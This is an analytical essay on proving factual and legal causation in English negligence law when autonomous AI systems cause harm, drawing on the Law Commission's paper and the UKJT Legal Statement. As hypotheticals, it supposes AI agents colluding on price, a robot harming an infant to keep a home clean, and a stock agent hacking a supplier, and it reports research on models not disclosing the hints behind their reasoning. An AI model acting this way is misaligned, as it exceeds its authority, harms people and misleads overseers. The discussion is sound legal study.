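# Legal causation when an autonomous AI system stands between human conduct and harm

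## The question the Law Commission asked and the tests a court applies

In English law, a person who suffers harm can usually recover compensation only from someone whose wrongful conduct caused it. Courts developed the rules on this link, called causation, in cases where people acted directly or through things that did roughly what people made them do, such as a driver hitting a cyclist or a factory filling its workers' lungs with dust. Causation is harder to establish when no person has decided what an AI system will do in a given case, because the system's output then stands between something a person did (writing the software, selling it, switching it on) and the injury. English courts have had few occasions to decide whether that person still caused the injury.

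The Law Commission took up the question on 31 July 2025 in *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by Laura Burgoyne, Michael Workman and Saiba Ahuja. The Commission is the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms. Its publications usually contain proposals, but this one has none. Burgoyne's team wanted to start a discussion and identify the areas of law that most need reform, and they kept the paper too general to support recommendations. They also worried that a business unable to tell who would pay for an accident may struggle to get insurance, and that an injured person may then have only the state to turn to.

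Two properties of modern AI matter most to the argument. Autonomy is a system's ability to pursue objectives with little or no human input, control or oversight. Adaptiveness is its ability to learn and so change its outputs over time. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat professional players of the board game Go, had both. No person chose its moves or taught it its strategies, and one move that expert observers thought was a mistake proved sound later in the game. In older "rule-based" programs, people wrote every rule, the same input gave the same output, and people could usually trace a bad result to a bad rule and whoever wrote it.

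The Commission's team expected both properties to increase with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with minimal supervision. Their examples range from an agent that books a holiday to the agents of two competing firms colluding on price without either firm knowing.

They also add opacity, the difficulty of finding out why a system produced a given output. Some of it comes from secrecy, since developers guard the details of valuable models. The rest comes from the models themselves, which are mathematical functions so large that even the people who built them often cannot explain a particular result. The difference matters in litigation because a judge can order a company to hand over documents but cannot obtain an explanation that nobody has.

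An injured person cannot sue an AI system as they could sue a company, because English law does not recognise the system as a legal person. It has no rights, duties or money. The claimant (the person suing) must therefore find a human being or an organisation that is liable for what the system did, and there may be many candidates, from the firm that prepared the training data to the end user. If no natural or legal person is liable for the harm, there is a liability gap. The Law Commission thought such gaps might arise, and that they were more likely with highly autonomous and adaptive systems, which are harder to predict and control.

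Parliament could close some gaps by making AI systems legal persons. The law already treats companies as persons, and New Zealand has done the same for a river. The Commission's team gave arguments for and against. Legal personality would provide a defendant, and might encourage innovation by separating developers from liability. But it might also help developers evade responsibility, and a claimant would gain little from suing a system with no assets. A court would also need a standard for judging the system's care, and it is unclear whether that should be the standard of a competent human when the system is better than people at some things and worse at others. The team doubted that any system of 2025 was advanced enough to be made a legal person, and for now courts must still look for a responsible person or organisation.

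### The order of questions in a negligence claim

Where no contract settles who pays, that search usually relies on negligence, the branch of civil law that deals with careless harm. The claimant must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable care to protect people in the claimant's position. The claimant must then show that the defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of a reasonable person in the same role. The third requirement is factual causation, which means the harm would not have happened but for the breach. The fourth is legal causation, which depends on further rules about whether a factual cause counts in law. The claimant must prove the facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that they are more likely true than not.

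Only some criminal offences, such as causing death by careless driving, require the prosecution to show that the defendant caused a particular result. For these offences, the prosecution must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, which is a higher standard than civil courts apply. If an AI system's output is unexplained, the same evidence could be just enough to persuade a civil judge of causation but still require a jury to acquit.

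The Commission's account of legal causation comes close to equating it with foreseeability, the requirement that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen harm of the kind that occurred. It treats an intervening act separately, as one way for a defendant to challenge the chain of causation. An intervening act (*novus actus interveniens* in older judgments) is a later act or event that breaks the chain and frees the earlier wrongdoer from liability for the resulting harm. This compressed account is defensible in a short paper for a wide audience, but a court has more to consider.

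The UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021) shows that satisfying the "but for" test is not always enough to establish liability. Ms Meadows asked her doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and Dr Khan negligently led her to believe that she did not. She later had a son with haemophilia and autism. If she had known she was a carrier, she would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy. The "but for" test was therefore satisfied for everything that followed from the birth, including the autism. But the court held Dr Khan liable only for the costs of the haemophilia, because Ms Meadows had consulted the practice about that risk alone and the doctor's duty did not extend to unrelated risks that might arise in any pregnancy.

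Lord Hodge and Lord Sales, who gave the main judgment, set out six questions for a court to take in order:

1. Is this kind of harm one for which a person can sue in negligence?
2. Against which risks did the defendant have a duty to take care?
3. Did the defendant breach that duty?
4. Is the loss a consequence of the breach?
5. Is there a close enough connection between the loss and the subject of the duty?
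6. Is the loss nevertheless irrecoverable because it is too remote, because it has a different effective cause, or because the claimant avoided it or should have done?

A court considers foreseeability mainly at the last question, under remoteness, and also considers an intervening act there, as the "different effective cause". The second and fifth questions concern the scope of the duty and could matter a good deal for AI. By the reasoning in *Khan*, a company whose software checks scans for tumours might be liable if the software missed a tumour, but not if it missed an unrelated illness visible on the same scan.

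Lord Burrows agreed with the result but found the six steps neither helpful nor necessary in that case. He preferred seven questions of his own, which he regarded as closer to the conventional structure. The order of the steps therefore depends partly on the judge's preference. Under either version, a claimant who has proved a breach and a foreseeable injury may still have more to prove.

### Two worries and a cleaning robot

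The Law Commission identified problems for AI cases at both stages of causation, factual and legal. A claimant who cannot find out why a system produced an output may be unable to prove that better training, design or deployment would have prevented the harm. Even if the claimant proves factual causation, the defendant may argue that the unpredicted output was an intervening cause, or that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

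The paper illustrates foreseeability with one example. A company builds an AI system into a domestic robot and sells it to consumers. The robot cleans and does minor maintenance without direction or oversight. Its makers designed it to identify people and avoid harming them, and they followed all applicable standards and regulations. It never hurt anyone in an enormous number of rigorous tests. One robot then injures an infant while cleaning a home, and nobody knows why. The system may have misidentified the infant as rubbish, or it may have determined that the home would stay cleaner if something stopped the infant from dirtying it.

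The potential defendants will argue that they could not reasonably have foreseen this. If a court agreed, there might be no one liable. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because in negligence even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone could have foreseen the exact mechanism. Anyone can foresee that a machine moving around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant. The two rival explanations for the robot's behaviour make no difference here, since each ends in an injury of that kind.

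The infant's family may still lose. Liability in negligence requires a breach, and the defendants committed none if they took all reasonable precautions against the risk. The claim then fails before causation needs to be argued. This is a slightly odd result for an example that the Commission's team chose to illustrate causation, and it follows from their assumption that the robot's makers were not at fault.

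The causal difficulty returns if the makers never tested the robot near a crawling child. There is then probably a breach, but the family must also show that such tests would have revealed the fault and led the makers to correct it, which is hard when nobody can identify the fault. Courts allow limited exceptions to the "but for" test. The family would also have a claim that the example leaves aside, because a robot is a physical product and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence.

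The Commission's team, citing work by the legal scholar Sandy Steel, raised an awkward consequence of the reasoning on foreseeability. If people know in general that autonomous and adaptive systems behave unpredictably, perhaps every harm from such a system is reasonably foreseeable, however improbable the particular accident. With AI, the team wrote, "unexpected outcomes are expected." Foreseeability would then rule out few claims, and liability would depend almost entirely on whether the defendant had been careful enough. How far that is true depends on how broadly a court describes the harm the defendant had to foresee.

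Suppose everyone was careful and the infant's family recovers nothing in negligence. The Law Commission was cautious about calling that a defect in the law. People and companies already cause harm for which nobody has to pay, as when a careful driver injures a pedestrian. On the Commission's approach, a gap calls for reform only if it is unsatisfactory given the reasons for imposing liability. That approach is sensible, but it depends on a policy question that the paper does not try to answer. People who think liability exists to punish carelessness will see little wrong with the robot case, while those who think it exists to compensate victims, or to place the cost of accidents on those best able to prevent or insure against them, will see a good deal wrong with it.

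### The Legal Statement of July 2026

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce had already begun work on the same problem, with a narrower aim. The taskforce is a group of lawyers, judges and academics that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The Ministry of Justice supports it, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs it. It set up a subcommittee on AI harms in December 2024, consulted on a draft in January and February 2026, and published its final Legal Statement on 7 July 2026. Matthew Lavy KC led the drafting, working with fellow barristers Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the Law Commission's paper, was in the expert group that the drafters consulted.

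The Legal Statement is 130 pages long and is not legally binding. It describes how existing law probably applies. According to the Law Gazette, Lavy said at the launch that "we deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be." Judges may well give the statement weight anyway. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports that English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, and later legislation reflects them. However, the taskforce's job is to promote English law, which gives it some reason to find that law adequate.

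Its drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and they use "autonomous" more broadly than the Law Commission does. For them, autonomy covers an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. A tool that reads medical scans for a radiologist, who then checks every result, has little autonomy in the Commission's sense because a human oversees it closely, but it can still be AI under the taskforce's definition. The drafters also considered basing their analysis on adaptiveness. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* explains that they decided against it because any legal problem that adaptiveness creates would already arise from autonomy as they had defined it.

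The scope is private law and unintended harm. Criminal law is outside it, so a prosecutor asking whether a developer "caused" a death through an AI system will find only the Law Commission's few paragraphs on the point. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* lists further exclusions, including competition claims, intellectual property, data protection and the use of AI by public authorities.

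Within those limits, the taskforce generally considers existing law adequate. It sees "no conceptual reason" why the principles of negligence cannot apply to AI failures, though it accepts that no court appears to have applied them in that way yet. But A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce acknowledges courts may find it difficult to hold providers of the most autonomous systems liable unless the law of negligence and related wrongs develops further.

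Respondents to the consultation had pressed the drafters on liability gaps, and Lavy took up two at the launch. The first is a general form of the robot case, in which someone reasonably deploys an AI system, harm results, and the 1987 Act does not help if the system is pure software. The second is proof of causation. Lavy conceded that certainty might have to wait for decided cases, but he thought the gap more theoretical than real because judges have found ways to deal with hard causal problems before. The law firm Mishcon de Reya was less reassured when it reviewed the draft. Its *AI & liability* (2026) accepts that the taskforce may be right, but adds that until courts have dealt with the opacity of these systems, nobody can tell how much it will obstruct claims.

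## Showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's fault

To satisfy the "but for" test, a claimant must identify the breach, describe what a careful defendant would have done instead, and show that the harm would not then have happened. Lawyers call this imagined version of events the counterfactual. For the cleaning robot, the counterfactual is that its makers tested it near a crawling child.

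A claim can fail even when the breach is obvious, if the harm would probably have happened anyway. In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol* (1962), a steel erector fell to his death on a day when his employers had no safety belt for him. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected his widow's claim because he would probably not have worn a belt. A patient's claim could fail for the same reason if a hospital carelessly switched off the warnings on an AI prescribing tool. If the staff habitually clicked past those warnings, switching them off may have made no difference.

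### Choosing the comparison

The court should compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had not been at fault, which usually does not mean a world in which nobody used AI. Suppose a hospital adopts a tool that reads scans but never checks how well the tool works on images from the hospital's older scanners, and the tool misses a tumour on one of those images. If it was reasonable to use the tool, the hospital's fault was failing to make the check, so the court should ask what a hospital that had made it would have done with this scan. It might have sent images from the older machines for a second reading, for instance, and the second reader might have found the tumour. The patient may argue that a radiologist working alone would have seen the tumour, and the hospital may reply that its radiologists miss more tumours than the tool does, but neither argument answers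 the court's question.

The right comparison therefore depends on the breach. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the Legal Statement's drafters expect courts to ask how a defendant tested the AI, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. A world without the AI is the correct comparison only if using AI was itself the fault. If the fault was failing to use AI, the correct comparison is a world in which the defendant used it. *FutureProof* (Mills & Reeve, 2026) gives the drafters' example of a radiologist who negligently fails to use an affordable and highly effective tumour-detection system. That patient may find causation unusually easy to prove, since an expert can run the system on the stored scan.

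The fault must also come before the harm. In *Davies v Bridgend* (2024), summarised in LawTeacher's *Case Summaries*, Japanese knotweed had spread from a council's land and reduced the value of a neighbour's house. The council was in breach of duty only from 2013, after the house had lost value. Taking care from then on would not have prevented the loss, so the Supreme Court awarded nothing. Likewise, a developer's failure to act on reports of a fault in June did not cause an injury in May.

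Even with the right comparison, a claimant may be unable to prove causation for two reasons. Someone may have destroyed the evidence, tampered with it or never collected it. Or the records may be complete, but nobody can explain why the model acted as it did.

### When nobody kept the record

For missing evidence, the Legal Statement relies on *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). Mr Keefe had worked on the company's ships and lost some of his hearing. The company should have measured the noise on board but never did, so there were no readings. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's own breach of duty has made proof difficult, a judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. As Mandagere explains, the Legal Statement suggests this could help a claimant if an application developer, the company that builds a product for a particular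 use on top of a model, should have recorded certain inputs but did not. It could also apply to a professional who should have recorded in writing why an output seemed reliable.

*Keefe* applies only if the defendant had a duty to keep the record, and it is not yet clear which records a reasonable AI company keeps, or for how long. The claimant must also have some evidence that the judge can view benevolently. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa* (2019), another deafness case, the Court of Appeal held that a missing noise survey does not oblige a judge to find for the worker, and that any inference depends on the facts. Finally, the principle works only against the party at fault for the missing evidence. If a software supplier carelessly deletes its logs and the patient sues only the hospital, it is hard to see why the judge should view the hospital's evidence more critically.

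Lawyers therefore have good reason to ask for records early. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends preserving audit logs, metadata, test documents and model cards (documents describing a model's intended uses and limitations).

### What an error rate can prove

Even without a record of why one output went wrong, there may be figures on how often such outputs go wrong. In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI tool to recommend drug doses, and the developer releases an update without testing it. The tool made 3 harmful errors in every 10,000 uses before the update and makes 8 afterwards. A wrong dose recommended by the updated tool injures a patient, and nobody knows whether the old version would have made the same mistake.

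If the update only added errors, 3 of every 8 harmful errors would have happened anyway and the update caused the other 5. The chance that the update caused this patient's injury is (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5%, so causation is more likely than not. If the rate had risen only from 3 to 5, the chance would be (5 − 3)/5, or 40%, and the patient would fail the ordinary test. So, on this reasoning, the error rate must more than double for a claimant to succeed. The patient at 62.5% recovers in full, but the patient at 40% recovers nothing, because in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for the lost chance of a better medical outcome.

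Updates often fix some errors and introduce others, so assuming that this one only added errors can understate the chance that it caused the injury. Suppose it corrected 2 of the 3 old errors and introduced 4 new ones. The rate is still 5 in 10,000, but 4 of the 5 errors are now new, so the chance that the update caused the injury is 80%. The simple formula's 40% is therefore a minimum, and the claimant may have a much stronger case if an expert can compare the two versions error by error.

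The patient must also show that reasonable tests would have stopped the release, because the developer's fault was releasing the update untested. If a reasonable developer would have run 1,000 test cases, a tool that makes 8 harmful errors per 10,000 uses would have about a 45% chance of producing no harmful errors in those tests. A single error would not prove much either, because the old version would sometimes make one too. The patient therefore needs evidence that a reasonable developer would have run more test cases or concentrated them on patients like this one.

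English judges are wary of such figures. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an office worker had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Dust at her workplace had raised her risk by only 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The Supreme Court allowed the claim under the special rule for mesothelioma from *Fairchild* (2002), so it did not need to decide whether a doubling of risk is enough to prove causation in an ordinary case. The judges discussed the point anyway and disagreed. Lord Phillips accepted that a doubling of risk could sometimes prove causation. Lord Rodger thought that a court needs something more, because statistics do not show what happened in the individual case. Lord Dyson saw no reason in principle why strong enough statistics could not prove causation on their own. The patient at 62.5% has an arguable claim, but it would be safer with evidence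 about this particular dose.

### Running the system again

That evidence may come from the tool itself. The Legal Statement anticipates that experts will fill some gaps by experiment, and A&O Shearman mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. In the dosing case, an expert could run both versions of the tool on the patient's own data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new version recommends the harmful dose in 400 of 1,000 runs and the old version in 10 of 1,000. The same formula now gives (400 − 10)/400, or 97.5%. Because this figure concerns this patient rather than the average patient, it largely answers Lord Rodger's objection.

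Experiments like this are seldom possible when a person made the mistake, because nobody can send the same tired driver to the same junction a thousand times. The experiments also show that a claimant can sometimes satisfy the "but for" test without knowing how a model works inside. If replacing the new version with the old one reliably removes the error, the court does not need an explanation of the model's mathematics.

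The expert has to test the system that caused the harm, which requires the same model version, input and settings, along with any hidden instructions the developer added and any documents the system looked up. If the developer has since updated the model and kept no copy, the expert can only test a different system and argue that it is similar enough. An adaptive system poses the same problem even without a formal update, because it may have learned or lost the fault since the accident. Someone must therefore have saved its state at the time. If the system was an agent dealing with live websites or other agents, the expert would also have to reconstruct their responses.

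Outputs can also vary when all of these things stay the same. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The cause was tiny differences in the arithmetic, which depended on how many other requests the server was handling at the time. When the company's engineers rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers were identical. Exact replay is therefore possible, but only if someone designed the service for it before the accident. Otherwise an expert can estimate how often the error occurs but cannot recreate the event, and ten runs without the error show only that it is not very common.

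Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute. The Law Commission warned that such explanations are unreliable because they come from the same statistical process as the original output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by putting hints in questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Those models are now old, but a judge would want evidence that newer ones disclose such influences more reliably before relying on their explanations. *Black is the new orange* (Padovan, Martins and Reed, 2022) argued that explainable AI, a set of techniques for finding out what drove an output, would make liability easier to determine. These techniques could suggest what to test, but to establish causation an expert would still want to change the suspected factor and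 see whether the output changes.

### When nobody can say why the model acted

When the experiments are inconclusive, the drafters point to two exceptions to the "but for" test and, according to Mills & Reeve, see no reason why either could not apply to AI.

The first exception comes from *Fairchild*. Several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma. Scientific evidence could not establish whose asbestos was responsible, so every employer would have escaped liability under the ordinary test. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. The drafters suggest that "the scientific impossibility of showing the correct counterfactual" for a black-box system might lead a court to take a similar approach.

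I do not expect that often, and the judges in *Fairchild* gave reasons to doubt it. 2TG's *Causal uncertainty in PI claims* (2022), a set of slides from a barristers' chambers, lists the conditions Lord Bingham laid down, including that the court could effectively discount every cause other than the wrongful exposure. He said his opinion applied to cases meeting each condition "and to no other case." *Sienkiewicz* later relaxed the condition about other causes to allow for asbestos in the general environment. But the House of Lords in *Fairchild* had also left standing its earlier decision in *Wilsher v Essex* (1988). In that case a premature baby lost his sight, and the hospital's mistake with oxygen was only one of several different possible causes. The claimant could not win by showing that the mistake had added to the risk.

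An unexplained AI output will often look more like *Wilsher*, because the cause may be poor training data, a badly worded instruction from the user, a faulty sensor, or an error that care would not have prevented. The dosing tool is a better candidate for *Fairchild*, since its old and new errors injure patients in the same way. But a court that applied the exception there would let a claimant with a 40% case win, and it would need a reason not to do the same in ordinary medical claims. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* reports that the judge who rejected claims over Covid deaths in care homes had this worry, that treating a contribution to risk as a contribution to harm would bring in *Fairchild* "without its controls."

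A claimant who succeeds under *Fairchild* might still not recover full damages. In *Barker v Corus* (2006) the House of Lords held that a defendant liable under *Fairchild* pays only in proportion to the risk it created. Parliament reversed that only for mesothelioma, so the 40% patient might receive about 40% of the damages. Courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, as A&O Shearman notes, although some lawyers argue that they could. For now, it offers little to a business that has lost money because of an AI agent.

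According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the second exception, material contribution to damage, covers cases where several parties' breaches combined to produce one harm and no single breach was necessary or sufficient for it. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the drafters' example, in which two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold.

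The illustration, as told, does not quite show why the exception is needed. Suppose the river becomes harmful above 70 units and each of the two plants discharges 40. If either plant had been careful, the level would have stayed at 40, so each plant's breach satisfies the ordinary test. The exception is needed when there are three such plants. The total is then 120, and it would still have been 80 if one plant had been careful. Each operator could truthfully argue that its own breach made no difference, so without the exception all three might escape liability.

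According to the firms' summaries, the Supreme Court recently endorsed this principle in general terms. They don't name the case, but it is most likely *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), a dispute about insurance for businesses that closed during the Covid pandemic. The court used the example of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. According to St John's Chambers' *Material contribution*, the Court of Appeal in *Holmes v Poeton* (2023) noted that the Supreme Court had approved the legal scholar Jane Stapleton's analysis of such cases in *Arch*. But *Arch* was about the meaning of insurance policies, so a negligence claimant can use it only by analogy.

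Mandagere reports that the Legal Statement also limits the principle to harm from multiple wrongdoers that would not have happened without their combined actions. Some English cases apply the principle more widely. In *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008), negligent hospital care and an illness that was nobody's fault together weakened a patient, who then choked and suffered brain damage. She was awarded full damages. Under the Legal Statement's narrower version, the principle might not cover harm from a negligent update combined with a flaw in the model that was nobody's fault.

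The other limit, which is more serious for AI, is that the claimant must still prove that the breach contributed to the harm. In *Holmes*, a worker blamed his Parkinson's disease on a solvent. As CMS's *Causation of indivisible diseases* explains, the Court of Appeal accepted that the principle can cover an illness that further exposure does not make worse. The worker still lost, because the evidence did not show that the solvent had helped to cause his disease. Material contribution helps when a court knows the causes and there are too many of them. It does not help if nobody can say why a model acted, because then nobody can say that the bad training data contributed.

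### Are these problems worse than in other fields?

The taskforce's draft concluded that the evidential problems with AI are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, gives this some support. On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated for twenty months with detailed data from the car. It found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and they had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response. Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software drove. The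 safety operator was looking at her phone, and Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. They listed Uber's weak safety management, Arizona's thin oversight and Herzberg's own choice of where to cross as contributing factors. Even a very full investigation therefore left several causes. That need not defeat a claim, because a harm can have more than one "but for" cause and a claimant needs to show only that a defendant's breach was one of them. The investigation also included a good counterfactual experiment, in which Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the rest.

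But all of this depended on a public body with legal powers and a car that had recorded what its software was doing, and an ordinary claimant starts with much less. *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the response of the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) to the draft, describes a fridge that overheats and catches fire after a software update. The owner has the fridge but probably not the software, and so has no obvious way to find a defect in it. APIL expects law firms to see such cases as very risky, which would leave injured people struggling to find a lawyer. APIL's members earn their living from claimants, but its point is fair. *Keefe* does not solve the problem, because a judge's benevolence at trial cannot help someone who could not afford to bring a claim. The Law Commission had raised similar concerns about the cost of experts and about developers who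 treat technical details as trade secrets.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee argued that American causation doctrine, which courts built around human conduct, may not work when applied to learning algorithms. *Causation in Civil Law and the Problems of Transparency in AI* treats transparency as indispensable for proving causation in many cases. Both arguments seem too strong where an expert can run the system again, since experiments can prove causation even if the model stays opaque. They are much more persuasive where the version that was running at the time is no longer available or only the defendant can run it.

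According to the Law Gazette, Lavy, the Legal Statement's lead drafter, gave mesothelioma as his example of how courts cope with hard causal questions. The example offers limited reassurance about AI, because the courts made an exception for mesothelioma and then kept it narrow. Scientists had also studied the disease for decades, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months, before anyone outside the company has measured how often it goes wrong.

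## Deciding whether the AI's unpredicted act, or someone's misuse, ends responsibility

Even if a claimant proves factual causation, the defendant may argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, or that a later act by the AI system or by someone misusing it broke the chain of causation.

The first defence often fails because English courts require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning one of the boys. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could have expected a child playing with a paraffin lamp to get burnt, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

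In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left a rotting boat on its land. Two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because the council could foresee only that children might climb on the boat and fall through the planks. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that the council should have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and that some physical injury might follow. Lord Hoffmann added that the council accepted it should have removed the boat anyway, so preventing this accident would have involved no extra expense. The same point could count against an AI developer who skipped a test that would have caught both an ordinary failure and a bizarre one, even if the bizarre failure caused the harm.

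### How broadly to describe the harm

Courts sometimes describe the foreseeable accident more narrowly. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid slipped into a vat of molten cyanide at a factory. People there knew that a splash could burn someone. Instead, the lid reacted with the heat, and a minute or two later the vat erupted and burned Mr Doughty. He lost because the Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, but defendants can still cite it to argue for a narrow description of the foreseeable accident.

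The Law Commission worries that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". How far that worry is justified depends on how specifically we describe what must be foreseeable. Every AI harm is foreseeable if it is enough that an AI system might do something unexpected and hurt someone, but none is if the description must include the particular inputs and the output they led to.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues for describing the accident broadly. Writing about American law, Lior sorts AI accidents into malfunctions, misuse and alignment failures, in which the system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. Malfunctions cause little difficulty, since everyone expects a faulty machine to do damage. Alignment failures are harder because experts warn about them as a class but cannot say which one will happen next. Lior thinks courts should look at the class, because AI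 companies know about the problem and sell the technology anyway. Under a narrower test, they could escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability of their own products.

The argument about incentives is strong, but Lior extends it very far. One example Lior uses to show that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable is the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the earth's resources to do it. If a thought experiment is enough to make a harm foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement no longer excludes any harm.

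"Alignment failure" also describes how harm comes about, and under *Hughes* that is largely irrelevant. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a heart patient who dies after a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves them down the surgery list. An English court would not need to decide whether anyone could have predicted the scheduling error, because every hospital knows that heart patients may die if they wait too long.

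The breadth of the description matters much more when the harm itself is unusual for the product. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to reorder stock, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to look up prices. The shop could foresee a bad order, but whether it could foresee a break-in depends on what people knew about such agents at the time.

Abungu proposes a compromise for American courts. They would use broad categories of harm to decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, and leave the jury to examine the particular injury under proximate cause, the American counterpart of legal causation. The reason for this broad approach to duty is that developers often choose performance over interpretability, so they are partly responsible for the unpredictability. That is a good argument against a developer but a weak one against the shop, which had no say in the design. *Acting with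 AI* (2026) objects that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty but not to divide fault between a developer and a user. English courts divide fault in a separate step, after deciding who is liable.

Even if foreseeability is read very broadly, liability need not be unlimited, because the scope of the duty also limits it. In the case that led to the rule in *Khan v Meadows*, Lord Hoffmann imagined a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is sound. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have missed and has an accident unrelated to the knee. Accidents on mountains are foreseeable, but the doctor's duty concerned only the knee, so the doctor is not liable. The result should be the same if the advice comes from a medical chatbot. The limit works best when the defendant gave advice or made a check for a particular purpose. It will rarely help the maker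 of a machine that physically injures someone, because the maker's duty usually exists to prevent such injuries.

### The knife maker and the child

The second defence depends on who acted after the defendant. A free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks the chain of causation. Courts regard adults as responsible for their own choices, and someone who decides to do harm is the obvious person to sue or prosecute.

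There are exceptions, especially where the defendant had control over the other person. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island at night while the officers in charge of them slept, and damaged a yacht. Although the boys had acted deliberately, the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, since this was the sort of thing likely to happen if nobody watched them.

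Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the Legal Statement compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer presumably knows that some buyers will misuse its knives, but it is generally not liable for a stabbing because the criminal made an independent decision. An AI developer or deployer is likewise unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances must be for liability to arise.

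A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with a knife because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. The firm also points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to continue against a company that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably go to a dangerous breaking yard in Bangladesh. The court decided only that the claim was arguable, but it was prepared to consider that a seller might be responsible for a danger created by other people's conduct.

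Another difference is that a manufacturer can do nothing about a knife once it has sold it, while a company that runs a model on its own servers handles every request and can refuse one or close an account. The second exception could therefore apply to that company quite often. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is much more like the knife maker, though it still chooses what the model can do when it is released.

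When the AI acts on its own, Mandagere reports, the drafters instead compare it to a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation even if the child acts deliberately. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), for example, a boy of about four wandered out of a nursery school and into the road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The boy had left of his own accord, but the council was liable because it had made it too easy for him to get out.

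The drafters conclude from this that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable." Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, takes this to mean that greater autonomy makes the developer's liability more likely. The claimant must still prove a breach of duty, so this is not liability without fault. The exception also raises the problem of description again, because whether an act was foreseeable depends on how the court describes it. A court could call the stock agent's break-in "taking an unauthorised step to finish a task", which is easy to foresee, or "hacking a supplier", which is harder to foresee.

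The comparison with a child becomes less convincing as systems improve. Courts are lenient towards children partly because children do not understand the danger, and responsibility passes to them as they grow up. A capable model may be able to describe a danger better than the person using it. If the analogy held fully, such a model would eventually count as an adult and its acts would break the chain of causation. The developers of the most capable systems would then have the best defence, which is the reverse of what the drafters conclude.

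Their conclusion therefore needs a different justification. Freshfields' summary contains one, which is that although autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions, there may be nobody else the law can hold responsible for them. A victim can at least sue an adult whose act breaks the chain, but nobody can sue an AI system.

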